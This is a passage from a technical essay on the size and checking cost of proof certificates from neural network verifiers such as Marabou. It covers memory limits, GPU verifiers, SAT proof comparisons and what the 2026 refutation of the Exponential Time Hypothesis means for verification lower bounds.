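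Other results suggest the opposite. When Isac and colleagues checked Marabou's certificates with Carcara, the exact checker, checking took 0.87 times as long as solving on ACAS Xu but only 0.11 times as long on MNIST_FC. The MNIST_FC networks are larger, but the queries Marabou solved may have been the easy ones. Marabou's own checker took about 0.04 times as long as solving on MaxLeaky, where 89 percent of the averaged queries are UNSAT.

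A better test would keep the type of problem fixed and vary only its difficulty. Szeider's experiments with SAT solvers include one such pair, the van der Waerden numbers w(2;3,17) and w(2;3,18). The larger problem took 18 times as long to solve, but its proof was only 9 times as large and took 10 times as long to check. One explanation for this slower growth is that, as a problem gets harder, a solver does more work for each clause it learns, while each proof step lists only the clauses it uses.

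These proofs were in LRAT format. DRAT proofs lack LRAT's hints, so a DRAT proof can take longer to check than to find, even though it has no more steps than the solver's run. Whether checking time grows faster than solving time therefore depends partly on how much of the reasoning the format records.

### Queries missing from the averages

The 2025 averages leave out 59 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries, most of which ran out of memory without trimming. These 59 are probably harder than the rest. With dependency analysis, 29 of them reached the five-hour time limit. The included queries averaged 300 seconds with the same method, so these 29 each took at least 60 times as long.

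Without trimming, all 57 unfinished ACAS Xu queries ran out of memory and all 81 unfinished CORA queries ran out of time, because certificates grew faster on ACAS Xu. There, Marabou produced about 1,100 vectors per second of solving. Each vector has 605 entries of eight bytes, so certificates grew by 5.5 megabytes per second and would fill the 16-gigabyte limit in about 49 minutes. CORA's vectors are almost six times as long, but Marabou produced only about 39 per second, so memory would take about four hours to fill.

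Both limits probably make certificates look smaller and faster to check than they are. A memory limit excludes the queries with the largest certificates, which also tend to take longest to check. On CORA, the time limit seems to have covered checking as well as solving, so it would exclude queries whose certificates were slow to check even if Marabou had solved them. The averages could therefore miss an increase in the ratio among hard queries.

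When a run fails for lack of memory, the time its query would have needed is also unknown. A run that stops after 49 minutes might have needed another minute or another week. Trimming lets more of these runs finish, but it changes the certificates, so the trimmed results cannot show how the cost of untrimmed certificates would have grown.

### Verifiers on graphics processors

Isac and colleagues ran every experiment on a single CPU, but the fastest verifiers use graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of similar calculations at once. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how α,β-CROWN divides an input range into smaller ones and processes tens of thousands of them at the same time. Ladner and colleagues report that teams in the 2026 verifier competition could choose machines of equal cost with or without a GPU,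 and that the top eight tools all used a GPU.

The checkers for Marabou and APTP certificates run on CPUs, so a faster verifier increases checking time relative to solving time. If a GPU verifier produced 10,000 vectors for the CORA network in one batch, Marabou's checker would need about five and a half minutes to check them on a single core. Checking would take longer than solving unless the verifier took at least that long to produce the batch.

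The competition's time limits suggest how large the gap could be. Its CORA benchmark has 180 queries and a total limit of 1.5 hours, or 30 seconds per query on average. Isac and colleagues split each CORA query into nine parts, one for each wrong answer the network could give, and Marabou took an average of 1,278 seconds per part. At that rate, a full query would take 3.2 hours to solve. After greedy minimization, its nine certificates would take about 40 minutes to check, 80 times the competition's average limit for solving a query.

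This comparison is rough because the competition benchmark has nine networks and Isac and colleagues used only one. A GPU verifier would also search differently and produce a different certificate. But anyone who could solve a query in 30 seconds would see 40 minutes as the time certification takes, even though Marabou's checker is fast compared with Marabou itself.

Checking could also run on a GPU. The checker multiplies every vector by the same matrix, so it can combine thousands of vectors into one matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly. For 10,000 vectors and the CORA network, this takes about 5.7 billion multiplications, which a GPU can do in well under a second. The checker can process leaves in parallel because they do not depend on one another, and it can test each lemma separately as long as each test uses only bounds from earlier lemmas. A GPU checker would still have rounding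 errors, since GPUs are fast at floating-point arithmetic but not at exact fractions, and users would have to trust more complicated software.

Storage would then become the main problem. About half the nodes in a binary tree are leaves, so a batch of 10,000 subproblems might contain about 5,000 leaves. With the CORA network, the vectors for those leaves would take up 140 megabytes. A verifier that processed one such batch per second would write half a terabyte per hour.

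The networks in the competition are also much larger than those with measured certificates. Ladner and colleagues list benchmarks whose networks range from 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest network, VGGNet16, has about 13.6 million ReLU neurons in its standard form. With two equations per neuron, one dense vector for this network would take about 217 megabytes, and 74 of them would fill the memory that Isac and colleagues allowed. Vectors for networks of this size would have to be very sparse to be practical.

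The competition does not require certificates for UNSAT answers, so it provides no data on certificate cost for the leading verifiers. In 2026, the organisers tightened the rules for counterexamples. A violating input must now lie exactly within the allowed range. If the network's output misses the stated condition by up to 0.0001, the answer still earns full points but cannot be used against a tool that answered UNSAT.

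Because UNSAT answers need no evidence, users have to take them on trust. One entry, SobolBox, tests sample inputs and optimises from the most promising ones, and it can answer UNSAT if the outputs it finds stay within the allowed range. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Vibecheck, which placed second, uses conventional verification methods, but its developers had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it over two months. Certificates would let users rely on such a tool's answers without having to trust its code.

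### Why the certificates are gigabytes and not terabytes

The average untrimmed ACAS Xu certificate takes up at most about 1.5 gigabytes. The average CORA certificate has a sixth as many vectors, but they are longer, so it takes up about 1.4 gigabytes. The largest SAT proofs are more than a hundred thousand times as large as either.

SAT solvers write proofs at about the same rate, so this does not mean that neural network certificates are more compact. The four smaller problems in Szeider's experiments produced between 1.8 and 4.6 megabytes of LRAT proof per second of solving, compared with up to 5.5 for Marabou on ACAS Xu and 1.1 on CORA. The uncompressed DRAT proof for Schur number five comes to about 4.5 megabytes per second.

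The difference in size comes almost entirely from the length of the runs. An average ACAS Xu query took Marabou less than five minutes, while Schur number five took 14 processor years, about 1.7 million times as long. Its DRAT proof is about 1.4 million times as large as an average ACAS Xu certificate. Mathematicians have spent years of processor time on a single SAT problem because they considered the answer important enough, but the published certificate experiments for neural networks stop after a few hours per query.

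The experimental limits alone rule out terabyte certificates. At 5.5 megabytes per second, a terabyte would take about 50 hours on one CPU. The five-hour time limit would cap an ACAS Xu certificate at about 100 gigabytes, and the 16-gigabyte memory limit is reached long before that.

SAT solvers avoid this memory problem by writing each step to disk or sending it to a checker as they go. A neural network verifier could in principle do the same. Its checker goes through the tree depth first and needs each leaf's vector only once, so the verifier could write out each leaf as soon as it proves that leaf impossible. It would have to write lemmas before the leaves that use them, before knowing which lemmas were unnecessary. Trimming would have to happen later, as it does for SAT proofs. Longer runs could then produce terabyte certificates even on small networks.

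### Why some certificates may have to be long

These rates measure how much today's verifiers write, but a better verifier might find a much shorter proof of the same answer. Short proofs may not always exist, however. Most complexity theorists expect NP and coNP to differ, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, some UNSAT queries need certificates that grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the query, in any format that can be checked in polynomial time.

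This limit is relative to the size of the query, not the time needed to solve it. If a verifier could solve a query quickly, a record of its run would be a short certificate, which the checker could confirm by repeating each step. Queries that require long certificates must therefore take a long time to solve. So even if NP and coNP differ, it does not follow that certificate cost grows faster than solving cost.

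Even if the two classes were equal, short certificates would not be guaranteed in practice. Marabou's format might still need exponentially many leaves for some queries, and a verifier might be unable to find the short proofs that exist in another format.

### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, researchers could draw more precise conclusions from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment satisfies a formula whose clauses have three literals each. It states that for some constant c > 0, every 3-SAT algorithm takes at least 2^(c·n) time in the worst case, where n is the number of variables.

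If ETH is true, no verifier can solve every neural network query in time subexponential in the number of neurons N, meaning 2 to a power that grows more slowly than N. This is because a 3-SAT formula can be turned into a query about a network whose number of neurons is proportional to the number of variables and clauses, and it is enough, by a standard result, to consider formulas whose number of clauses is proportional to the number of variables.

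OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^O(n·log log n/√(log n)), times a polynomial in the formula's size. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another subexponential algorithm, which also counts the solutions. Both companies formalised their results in Lean.

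Lower bounds that rest on ETH, including the one for neural network verifiers, have therefore lost their support. Fortnow points out that they could still be true for other reasons. For 3-SAT, the result implies certificates of subexponential size, because a complete record of the new algorithm's run can serve as a certificate when it finds no solution.

The same does not follow for neural networks, because the translation turns 3-SAT formulas into network queries. This shows that verification is at least as hard as 3-SAT. Using the new algorithm for verification would require the reverse translation, from network queries into 3-SAT formulas, without adding too many variables.

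Subset Sum, the problem of whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target, shows why this is difficult. For example, the numbers could be 3, 5 and 9 and the target 10. A network can represent this question with one input between 0 and 1 for each number, where 1 means the number is included. For an input x in this range, x − ReLU(2·x − 1) is zero if x is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. The query can therefore force every input to be 0 or 1 by requiring the sum of these expressions to be at most zero. It also requires 3·x1 + 5·x2 + 9·x3 to equal 10. No subset adds up to 10, so the answer is UNSAT.

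For n numbers, this network needs n neurons for the expressions and n more to carry the inputs forward. If every UNSAT query had a certificate subexponential in the number of neurons, every Subset Sum problem without a solution would have a certificate subexponential in n. But according to Fortnow on Computational Complexity, the new algorithm doesn't improve on the best Subset Sum algorithms, which still take roughly 2^(n/2) time, because translating Subset Sum into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

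Networks have the same difficulty on a larger scale. A 3-SAT formula has to represent arithmetic bit by bit, with a variable for each intermediate result. Multiplying a 32-bit number by a fixed 32-bit weight can take about 32 additions of 32 bits each, which requires roughly 1,000 variables. An ACAS Xu network has 13,000 weights, so its formula would have about 13 million variables. Splitting on every neuron in the network produces at most 2^300 leaves. To compete with that, a 3-SAT algorithm would have to run in less than 2^(n/40,000) steps, where n is the number of variables.

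The new exponent falls too slowly for this. Even if the constant hidden by the big-O notation were 1, the exponent would not fall to n/2 until n = 2^256. Wider networks make the comparison worse, because the number of weights in a fully connected layer grows with the square of its width, while the number of neurons grows linearly.

The algorithm will not make practical SAT proofs shorter either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the algorithm's parameters that the version in the main text searches exhaustively on every formula with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables, and that the faster version in an appendix does so below 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that large. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning,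 the method SAT solvers already use.
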